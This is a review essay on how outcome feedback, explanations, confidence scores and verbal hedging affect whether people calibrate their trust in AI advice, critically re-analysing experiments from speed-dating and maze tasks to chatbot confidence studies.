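Even a good forecaster is sometimes wrong, so following good advice can make a prediction worse. When participants had moved towards the AI's prediction and then learned that their own prediction would have been closer, they relied on the AI less for the next couple. The coefficient for this effect was between −0.30 and −0.09 with feedback. Without feedback it was between −0.07 and 0.12, as expected, since these participants didn't know the advice had hurt them.

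A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster who gives probabilities. Suppose a participant estimates a 50 percent chance that a couple will match, the AI estimates 70 percent, and the participant thinks the AI's figure is 80 percent likely to be the right one. By Bayes' rule, that 80 percent falls to 71 if the couple does not match and rises to 85 if they do. Neither result justifies a large change in reliance on the AI, and with only 12 couples, some participants would have seen a good adviser do poorly by chance.

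Ahn and colleagues also conclude that feedback generally makes trust grow over time. Their evidence is a coefficient linking reliance on one couple to reliance on the next, which was between 0.06 and 0.17 with feedback and between −0.02 and 0.08 without. But this coefficient shows only that people who relied on the AI more than usual for one couple tended to do so again for the next, which could happen even if average reliance stayed the same or fell.

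### More reliance without better judgement

The speed-dating experiments measured how much participants trusted the AI, not whether that trust matched its reliability. Every participant saw the same AI, with about 79 percent accuracy, so the researchers couldn't check whether feedback would have lowered reliance on a less accurate one. A test of calibration needs at least two levels of reliability, as in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where feedback raised reliance on the assistant that had been right and lowered it on the one that had been wrong.

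Ahn and colleagues chose weight of advice because they wanted to measure the person's behaviour alone. A measure that counts accepting advice as proper trust when the advice is right and as over-trust when it is wrong also depends on the AI.

The accuracy results give some indication. Error is the distance between a prediction and the outcome, which is 100 if the couple matched and 0 if not.

| Feedback | Explanation | Overall change in error | Average change where error fell | Average change where error rose |
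|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | −14.6% | −30.7% (57% of cases) | +62.3% (21%) |
| No | Global | −17.0% | −34.1% (59%) | +60.8% (24%) |
| No | Local | −15.8% | −34.5% (59%) | +68.2% (24%) |
| Yes | None | −18.5% | −43.3% (57%) | +71.7% (23%) |
| Yes | Global | −22.1% | −46.7% (58%) | +71.3% (22%) |
| Yes | Local | −21.4% | −44.9% (59%) | +73.9% (22%) |

Among people who saw no explanations, feedback increased the average improvement from 30.7 to 43.3 percent and the average worsening from 62.3 to 71.7 percent. The share of predictions that improved was 57 percent with or without feedback. People with feedback made larger changes but weren't noticeably better at choosing when to make them.

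The percentages for worsening look alarming because they are relative to the starting error. An error that rises from 20 to 32 points grows by 60 percent but only 12 points, while one that falls from 60 to 42 shrinks by only 30 percent but by 18 points. This is how overall error could fall in every group.

In the published version, Ahn and colleagues examine more closely why the extra reliance helped so little. Feedback led some participants to overshoot the AI's prediction and others to move away from it. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, illustrates overshooting with a user who estimates 25 percent, sees that the AI predicts 50, and changes the estimate to 75.

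Average weight of advice can therefore rise even as people's final estimates move further from the advice. Suppose two people both start at 40 percent, the AI says 60, and both settle on 50. Each has a weight of 0.5. If one had instead settled on 80 and the other on 30, their weights would be 2 and −0.5. The average would rise to 0.75, although both people would be further from the AI's prediction.

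### An error measure that rewards overshooting

Even the modest gain in accuracy from feedback depends on how the researchers counted errors. If a couple really has a 70 percent chance of matching, the best forecast is 70 percent. But someone who says 70 will have an average error of 42 points, while someone who says 100 will have an average error of only 30:

- Forecast of 70: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42
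- Forecast of 100: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30

People who overshoot can therefore look more accurate on this measure without knowing more. Squared error doesn't have this flaw, and Ahn and colleagues used it to calculate participants' bonuses. For this couple, an honest forecast of 70 would have earned 39.5 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for a forecast of 100.

When Ahn and colleagues repeated their analysis with squared error, the benefit of feedback disappeared. The combined effect was between −0.09 and 0.08 standard deviations. They attribute this to squared error giving more weight to large mistakes, which feedback made more common. Together with the arithmetic above, this suggests that feedback made people bolder but did not improve their forecasts.

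Following the AI's figure exactly may not have been ideal either. Only about 18 percent of the couples in the full dataset matched, but Ahn and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of matches and non-matches. If its predictions were well calibrated for that balanced set, a prediction of 76 percent would correspond to a match probability of only about 41 percent for a couple drawn at random from the full dataset. The 12 couples in the experiment may have been more evenly split. Still, a user who fully adopts an AI's stated probability relies on it heavily, which is appropriate only if the probability is accurate.

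### When people accept more of everything

Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports that people who saw a clear model with few features could predict its output better. But they didn't follow it more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

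In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation in the same year. On a task that participants knew little about, none improved trust calibration. On a more familiar task, charts of feature importance and charts of feature contribution helped slightly. These are similar to the global and local charts in the speed-dating experiments.

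Fluent explanations from language models don't necessarily help people notice mistakes. Mishra and colleagues asked people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice and explanations from GPT-5.1. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent but did not lead people to override more of the wrong advice. The signal-detection measure d′ rose from about 0.27 to 0.35, which is still poor discrimination between right and wrong advice. The model wrote each explanation to support its own verdict, so participants also received arguments for its wrong answers.

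Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. People followed the AI more when the verdicts agreed, but did not become more cautious when they disagreed. Agreement did not indicate accuracy here, because the researchers had picked the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Outside the experiment, verdicts based on different evidence may well be more reliable when they agree, so perhaps people were applying a sensible rule where it did not hold.

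Some evidence favors explanations. Mishra and colleagues note that the explanations in Schemmer's hotel-review experiment led people to accept more of the right advice without overriding less of the wrong advice, so people distinguished better between the two. They also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation gave people a visible sign of the mistake and reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers.

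### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets someone verify the AI's answer. On this view, most experiments find little benefit from explanations because most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. For example, if an AI predicts whether a couple will meet again, a chart that gives attractiveness a weight of 12 percent does not help anyone check the prediction.

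Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, turned this idea into a theory of when people check an AI's answer. In their account, people can accept the answer, solve the problem themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. They weigh the effort of each option against what a right answer is worth to them.

The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

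A simple calculation shows why the same explanation might matter in one maze and not in another. Let a right answer be worth B, let solving the maze cost s and checking the path cost v, and let q be the chance that the AI is right. Assume that people who solve or check never make mistakes, and that those who find an error then solve the maze themselves:

- Accept: q × B
- Solve: B − s
- Check: B − v − (1 − q) × s

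With B at 50 cents and q at 80 percent, some plausible costs give these results, in cents:

| Task | s | v | Accept | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 3 | 2 | 40 | 47 | 47.4 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 20 | 5 | 40 | 30 | 41 |
| Hard maze, path in words | 20 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 31 |

People are better off solving the easy maze themselves even without an explanation, so adding one makes little difference to over-reliance. In the hard maze, they should accept the AI's answer unless they can easily check it.

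Explanations that highlighted a path through the maze did not detectably reduce over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but they did in mazes of 50 by 50. When written directions ("left, up, right") replaced the highlighting, people accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but participants had to trace every step themselves.

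People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Higher pay doesn't make people better at mazes within a few minutes, so at least some of their over-reliance must have been a choice to save effort. This counts against the idea that people accept wrong advice only because they can't see that it is wrong.

In one study, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong answers each, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several percent. The result also has limited practical use, because software that can colour an illegal path can also reject it without anyone checking the answer.

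### Why checking still depends on trust

Rearranging the formulas shows that checking pays better than accepting when:

v < (1 − q) × (B − s)

In the hard maze, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 6 cents. But users don't know how often the AI is right, so they act on what they believe. For someone who thinks it is right 95 percent of the time, the limit falls to 1.5 cents. This person trusts the AI too much to check a path that costs 5 cents to follow, so an explanation that would expose a mistake doesn't help them.

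People who check an AI's explanation can also learn how accurate the AI is. If they follow the path through a maze and find that it crosses a wall, they know the AI has failed and can lower their estimate of its accuracy. A good explanation can therefore provide outcome feedback before the decision. The maze experiments did not test whether this improves trust calibration, because the researchers tried to keep trust constant.

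Checking an answer against evidence seems to differ from reading the AI's reasons in how it relates to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the source documents more reported relying on it less. One participant wrote, "I considered whether the AI's decision was based off the evidence". However, people may check the evidence because they already distrust the AI.

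### Showing people a model's limitations

Before people use a system, developers can also explain where it tends to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in Britain, who judged an AI's predictions about 15 photographs of skin lesions. For each photograph, participants saw scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the reliability of the prediction, along with a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, both from 0 to 100. The best tenth of estimators could win a bonus.

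One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Three other groups saw either confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

Only this last group differed at all reliably from the group without examples. Ventura and colleagues compared participants' ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. Calibration differed between the two groups on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. On a general trust questionnaire, no difference remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. They call the effect inconsistent.

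It is also unclear whether the information about limitations caused it. The group that saw limitations had also seen examples, so comparing it with a group that saw neither can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers found no significant difference in the fairer comparison, with people who saw the same kinds of example but no limitations.

Ventura and colleagues give more weight to the cases that people saw. They divided the photographs into five sets, and the set explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, against 3 percent for the introduction. They infer that participants noticed differences in the AI's performance. However, much of the set's effect could result from how calibration is calculated. If everyone gives a rating of 70 regardless of the set, a person whose set has 70 percent accuracy will be perfectly calibrated, and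 a person whose set has 50 percent will be off by 20 points. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration even though nobody had noticed a difference in performance. The set explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants had little to learn from, because they never found out the true diagnosis and had no explanation they could check. Few lay people can tell from a photograph whether a mole is dangerous.

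### Are feature charts a fair test?

Supporters of explanations can object that the speed-dating experiments compared feedback with a weak kind of explanation, and Ahn and colleagues partly accept this. They tested one style of chart for each method, and suggest that other forms might do better, such as showing only the most important factors or what changes would alter the prediction. They also cite Krishna and colleagues' finding that leading explanation methods often disagree. If two charts show different reasons for the same prediction, at least one represents the model poorly.

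This reply has some merit, because the maze studies show that one explanation can reduce over-reliance where another with the same content does not. A result about bar charts can't show that feedback is better than explanations in general. But not every other kind of explanation will do better. Among the four kinds Wang and Yin studied, similar past cases and statements of what would have changed the prediction were the two that did not help.

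The mazes are also an unusually favourable test, because a path that avoids every wall and reaches the exit proves that the answer is right. An explanation can't provide such proof for a prediction that two people will want a second date, because the outcome depends on information that neither the model nor the user has. When outcomes are this uncertain, a better explanation might help people spot a model that uses bad reasons, but it couldn't help them identify which sensible predictions would turn out wrong.

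### Where each one is possible

Outcome feedback requires an outcome that someone can observe soon enough to be useful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a decisive answer. An explanation can accompany any answer, but it helps people judge that answer only if they have the knowledge and time to check the explanation.

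| | User can check the reasons | User cannot check the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome known soon | A programmer asks for a short function and runs it | A shop manager gets a forecast of tomorrow's sales |
| Outcome late or never known | A letting agent gets an answer with the relevant rule quoted | A patient gets an estimate of a distant health risk |

The programmer can use both explanations and outcome feedback. The shop manager can ignore the model's reasons and keep a record of its errors. For the letting agent, a link to the current deposit rules would be more useful than a chart of which words in her question mattered, because she can read the rules herself. The patient can do none of this and has to rely on someone else to have measured the system's accuracy.

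## Confidence scores and accuracy information

Users who can't check an answer may still know the system's overall accuracy, such as "right in 80 percent of cases", or its confidence score for that particular answer.

Overall accuracy helps a user decide whether to prefer a system to their own judgement or to another system, but not which of the system's answers to accept, because the figure is the same for all of them. If a letting agent is right 60 percent of the time and an AI is right 80 percent of the time, an agent with only these figures should accept every answer from the AI.

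Now suppose the AI also gives accurate confidence scores. On 75 out of 100 yes-or-no questions the score is 90 percent, and on the other 25 it is 50 percent. She can accept the 75 and answer the 25 herself, which changes her overall accuracy by:

gain = share of low-confidence answers × (her accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

| Her accuracy on the 25 questions | Overall accuracy if she answers them herself |
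|---|---|
| 40% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 87.5% |

A confidence score improves a user's decisions only if the user does better than the AI on questions where the AI is unsure. If the same questions are hard for both, the user can know exactly how far to trust each answer without making better decisions.

### Stated and observed accuracy

The best-known experiments on overall accuracy predate today's chatbots. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had people predict, with a model's advice, whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again.

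In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each. Some read that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on a large dataset, and others read nothing about its accuracy. After 20 predictions, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80 percent. Every group saw the same predictions from the model, so any difference between groups came from the stated accuracy.

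Before the feedback screen, people who had read a figure of 90 or 95 percent switched to the model's answer more often than the others did. The stated figure explained about 6 percent of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4 percent after it. A bonus of 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

Agreement with the model rose in every group, even among people who had read that it was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched its accuracy in the first half.

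The second experiment, with 757 people, created sharper conflicts between the stated accuracy (60 or 90 percent) and the observed accuracy (55 or 100 percent). The stated figure still affected how often people followed the model after they saw 100 percent accuracy, but it no longer had a detectable effect after they saw 55 percent. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, a wider gap between stated figures (50 and 90 percent) still mattered after an observed 55 percent, so the second experiment's result doesn't show that people had forgotten the stated figure. Observed accuracy also affected reliance, whichever figure people had read.

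It was reasonable to discount the stated figure after only 20 cases if the observed accuracy was far below it. Suppose a figure of 90 percent rests on 500 test cases, as in the first experiment. A model that is really 90 percent accurate would get 11 or fewer right in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20 cases. A user who sees 11 right should therefore suspect that the test cases were unlike the present ones, in which case the old figure deserves little weight. If the new cases are of the same kind, the user should add the 11 right out of 20 to the 450 right out of 500 and expect 89 percent. The same model would get 16 or fewer right in about one in eight sets, so an observed 80 percent is a poor reason to abandon a stated 90.

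Participants never learned which of the model's predictions were wrong, only how many. Neither figure could therefore help them decide which predictions to reject.

### Confidence in a single answer

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores, which vary between answers. People followed the model more when its confidence was above 80 percent and less when it was below 60, so their trust matched its reliability more closely from case to case. However, their final decisions were no more accurate.

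Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks. This follows from the formula above, but their experiment did not show it. Giving some participants a fact that the model did not have made no significant difference, perhaps because one extra fact was not enough to make people better than the model on the cases where it was unsure.

When people see both a model's overall accuracy and its confidence in a particular prediction, the overall accuracy may influence them more. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that confidence scores affected what people believed about a model's accuracy. However, the model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether people followed its predictions and how much they said they trusted it.

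A study of meal planning for people with diabetes had a more encouraging result. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 participants 20 questions each. They answered each question alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion plus one of six aids. Eighteen participants received each aid.

Without an aid, participants were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They switched to the right answer 42 percent of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, but switched to a wrong answer 46 percent of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that participants were 65 percent accurate alone and 68 percent accurate with the suggestion, although accepting every suggestion would have given about 78 percent.

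One aid showed the AI's confidence next to an estimate of the participant's own performance, and accuracy rose significantly (p = .004). Ratings of the AI's accuracy also rose, from 5.00 to 5.67. Trust ratings fell from 5.22 to 5.00, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The result is still uncertain. Participants saw the aid on their third attempt at each question, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking longer. The estimate of their own performance may have helped as much as the AI's score. The paper is inconsistent about the other aids. Chen and colleagues credit charts of past performance with significantly better accuracy in their abstract, but report only a borderline effect (p = .092) in their results.

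### Learning what a score means

A confidence score can be useful even when it is wrong as a probability. Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 99 percent confidence, and 40 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent. Users who take these scores literally will trust every answer too much, but those who have learned how often each score is right can use the scores to tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

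Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn how an AI's confidence relates to its correctness. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI judged to have more dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10 percent. Participants made 50 judgements about the AI, learned immediately whether each was right, and earned one cent for each right one. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning the relationship between confidence and correctness.

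The AI was right half the time in every condition. Li and Steyvers varied only the scores that went with its right and wrong answers:

| Condition | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
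| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Overconfident scores misled people at first. People who saw them judged 62 percent of the AI's wrong answers to be right in the first ten trials, but only 19 percent in the last ten. By then they were as accurate as people who saw the standard score.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they got no more than 60 percent of the last 20 trials right. By this test, 44 percent failed to learn the reversed score, compared with under 15 percent in each of the other conditions. The cutoff is rough, since someone with a true accuracy of 65 percent would still fail it about 40 percent of the time. But the gap between conditions is too wide for such errors to explain.

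### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers describe each participant with two numbers that change after every trial. Their model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is 0 for a probability of 50 percent, 2.2 for 90 percent and −2.2 for 10 percent:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and a higher b makes every answer seem more likely to be right. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly the person responds to differences in the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value, someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

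After each outcome, the model calculates a prediction error, δ, by subtracting perceived accuracy from 1 if the AI was right or from 0 if it was wrong. It then changes both numbers:

new b = old b + αb × δ

new w = old w + αw × δ × log-odds of stated confidence

The learning rates αb and αw set the size of the steps, and each can differ between right and wrong answers.

The average participant began with baseline trust b = 0.60 and sensitivity w = 0.69. Suppose the overconfident AI tells this person it is 90 percent confident. The log-odds of perceived accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or 2.12, which corresponds to 89 percent. The AI is wrong, so δ is −0.89. In this condition, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Baseline trust therefore falls by 0.46 × 0.89, or 0.41, and sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20, or 0.10.

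If the AI next reports 90 percent and is right, the rates are 0.29 and 0.55, and the two steps together give:

| | b | w | Perceived accuracy at a score of 50% | At a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.69 | 65% | 89% |
| After a wrong answer at 90% | 0.19 | 0.59 | 55% | 82% |
| After a right answer at 90% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 56% | 88% |

After one failure and one success, this person's trust in highly confident answers has almost recovered, while their trust in unconfident ones remains about 9 points lower. A model with a single level of trust could not reproduce this difference, because it would raise or lower trust in all answers together.

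By the last trial, sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every condition except the reversed one. Baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Based on these numbers, people in the overconfident condition began to expect a right answer once the confidence score passed about 66 percent, which was close to the best dividing line of 73 percent.

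Participants reacted to the score less sharply than an ideal judge, though, who would have a sensitivity of about 8 given how Li and Steyvers generated the scores. Part of this shortfall may come from the model, which assumes that a person who thinks an answer is 70 percent likely to be right will say "correct" 70 percent of the time, so careless clicks would look like low sensitivity.

In the model, the non-learners' sensitivity started out positive and ended at 0.01, while the learners' reached −2.15. So the non-learners stopped using the misleading score, which protected them from its errors but left them guessing.

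### A favourable setting

These results show what people can learn under good conditions. Participants saw the outcome of each trial immediately, whereas users of real systems often see it late or never. Li and Steyvers note this limitation, and also that participants could not form an independent opinion and completed only one short session.

The score was also unusually informative. On the log-odds scale, the average scores for right and wrong answers were 2 units apart, with a spread of 0.5 around each, so an ideal judge could be right 97 percent of the time. If the averages had been only 0.5 apart, that figure would have been 69 percent. Users would then have seen many wrong answers with high scores and right answers with low ones, and would have needed far more trials to learn how the score relates to accuracy.

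An AI that is wrong half the time also gives users many errors to learn from. If it were right 95 percent of the time, 50 trials would contain two or three errors, too few for users to tell whether the AI is wrong less often when its confidence is high.

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can recalibrate confidence scores themselves, designers may be able to tolerate some miscalibration. That might be true for people who use one stable system daily and find out whether its answers were right. But a new user would accept many wrong answers before learning to correct for the system's overconfidence, and might have to learn again when the provider changes the model.

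### Reporting where a system is weak

An AI can also report its accuracy on similar cases, which falls between overall accuracy and a score for one answer in how specific it is. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) built such an AI in *Beyond Predictions*. Their main model predicted whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year and was right 80% of the time. They trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict from the same facts whether the first would be right. The tree sorts people into groups, and the display shows how often the main model is right within each group, such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

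The second model was not very accurate. It scored 66 percent on data with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, where guessing would score 50 percent.

Behzad and colleagues recruited 272 people. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 cases for a bonus and learned after each whether their decision was right. The AI was wrong on eight cases. The researchers chose four of these so that the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were both misleadingly high, and four so that both were suitably low. The table shows how each kind of information multiplied the odds of accepting a prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone:

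| Information added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong, figures high | AI wrong, figures low | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 79.0% |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 79.6% |
| Confidence score | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 82.5% |
| Overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 81.5% |

The overall figure raised acceptance by about the same factor whether the AI was right or wrong, as expected, since it was the same for every prediction. The two case-by-case figures made people accept more correct predictions. They also made people accept fewer wrong predictions when the figure was low, but more when it was high. With the confidence score, someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong predictions with high figures would accept about 74 percent of them.

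Accepting every prediction would have given 80 percent accuracy. People who saw confidence scores did slightly better than the AI alone, making one more correct decision in every 40.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that the self-assessing AI helped people calibrate trust slightly better than a plain confidence score did. The data don't establish this, since neither difference in accepting wrong predictions was statistically significant, and the average accuracy of decisions was a point lower. The design also limited how much the results could differ. The researchers picked cases on which both figures were above 80 percent or both below it, so people could rarely get a warning from the second model that the confidence score didn't already give them.

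### Confidence in words

Chatbots can also express confidence with phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely". These are less precise than percentages, and people have to guess how often a chatbot that uses them is right.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to add a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Human raters sorted GPT-4o's phrases by strength, and software trained on those ratings sorted the phrases from the two Llama 3.1 models.

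When GPT-4o used a phrase expressing near-total certainty, it was wrong 15 percent of the time, ranging from 11 percent in English to 18 percent in Mandarin. The two Llama models were wrong 39 and 49 percent of the time when they used such phrases. Their certain answers were no more accurate than their hesitant ones, so users could not have judged accuracy from the wording. These models all date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current systems, but comparing a system's wording with its accuracy is still the right test.

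In the human part of the study, bilingual participants read difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hesitant answer in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues see this as a risk because it weakens the protection users get from the models' more frequent hedging in Japanese.

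But readers can sensibly give less weight to a hedge in a language where hedging is common. Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time. If it hedges on 20 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones in one language, 57 percent of its hedged answers are right. If it hedges on 55 percent of right answers and 70 percent of wrong ones in another, 76 percent are right. Whether the Japanese readers over-relied depends on how accurate the hedged answers were, not on how their reaction compared with their reaction to English.

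Percentages avoid some of this vagueness, but users also interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so the user didn't have to. Several moved between interpretations within one interview.

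Users may act differently depending on how they interpret a confidence score. If a ten-sentence answer carries a score of 80 percent, one user may think the whole answer is probably right, while another expects two false sentences and looks for them. A provider can reduce this confusion by stating what the score refers to.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people judged a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some answers came with confidence labels, percentages or sources, and others had no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

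That disappearance is partly reasonable, because once people have seen the outcome, the score adds nothing to what they know about that answer. But the score should still affect how much they believe the next one. In the interviews, people said that a confident mistake would be much worse than a hesitant one, and one person said, "I would probably not use AI again". Testing whether people really learn this way would require following them over many answers, as Li and Steyvers did.

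An AI's stated certainty can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Whether the AI was right made a smaller difference, about 5.8 compared with 5.7.

### Adjusting trust during use

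Instead of showing everyone the same information, a system could estimate how much each user trusts it and step in when that seems too high or too low. The medical assistant that Srinivasan and Thomason tested did this from users' trust ratings alone. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried a more ambitious version in a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. It calculates:

trust gap = estimate of the user's trust − estimate of the system's trustworthiness

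Both estimates run from 0 to 1. If the gap between them exceeds a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software records over-trust and displays a warning to verify the output. If the gap exceeds the threshold in the other direction, it records under-trust and displays a message that the system generally performs well. The software can also prompt the language model to correct or explain its answer.

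One participant in the legal task began with an estimated trust of 0.658, while the system's estimated trustworthiness was 0.925. The gap of −0.267 counted as under-trust before the chatbot had answered any questions. The 0.925 was the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, which shows little about how well it would handle this task. All 15 sessions began with under-trust for the same reason. The prototype therefore has the same weakness as overall accuracy figures, and could encourage people to rely on answers without specific evidence that they were right.

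During the sessions, the software relied on a hidden observer to measure trustworthiness. The observer decided when the system had done something that deserved more or less trust, entered a severity by hand, and sometimes made answers worse on purpose. Whether users accepted answers had a weight of about 85 percent in the estimate of their trust, so someone who accepted an answer after carefully checking it would look trusting.

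The demonstration was very small, with five people in each of the three tasks and 144 logged steps in total. It had no comparison group, and Ding and colleagues say they did not design it to establish what causes trust to change. In 16 of the 25 cases where the observer recorded a worsening, the estimate of the user's trust did not change. When the warning to verify the output appeared alone, that estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases of over-trust.

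Corrections narrowed the gap between the user's estimated trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness in all six cases where the software had recorded over-trust. But the observer counted each correction as evidence of a more trustworthy system, which raised the second estimate and automatically narrowed the gap. In three of the six cases, the user's estimated trust also rose, so the software could record better calibration while the user became more trusting.
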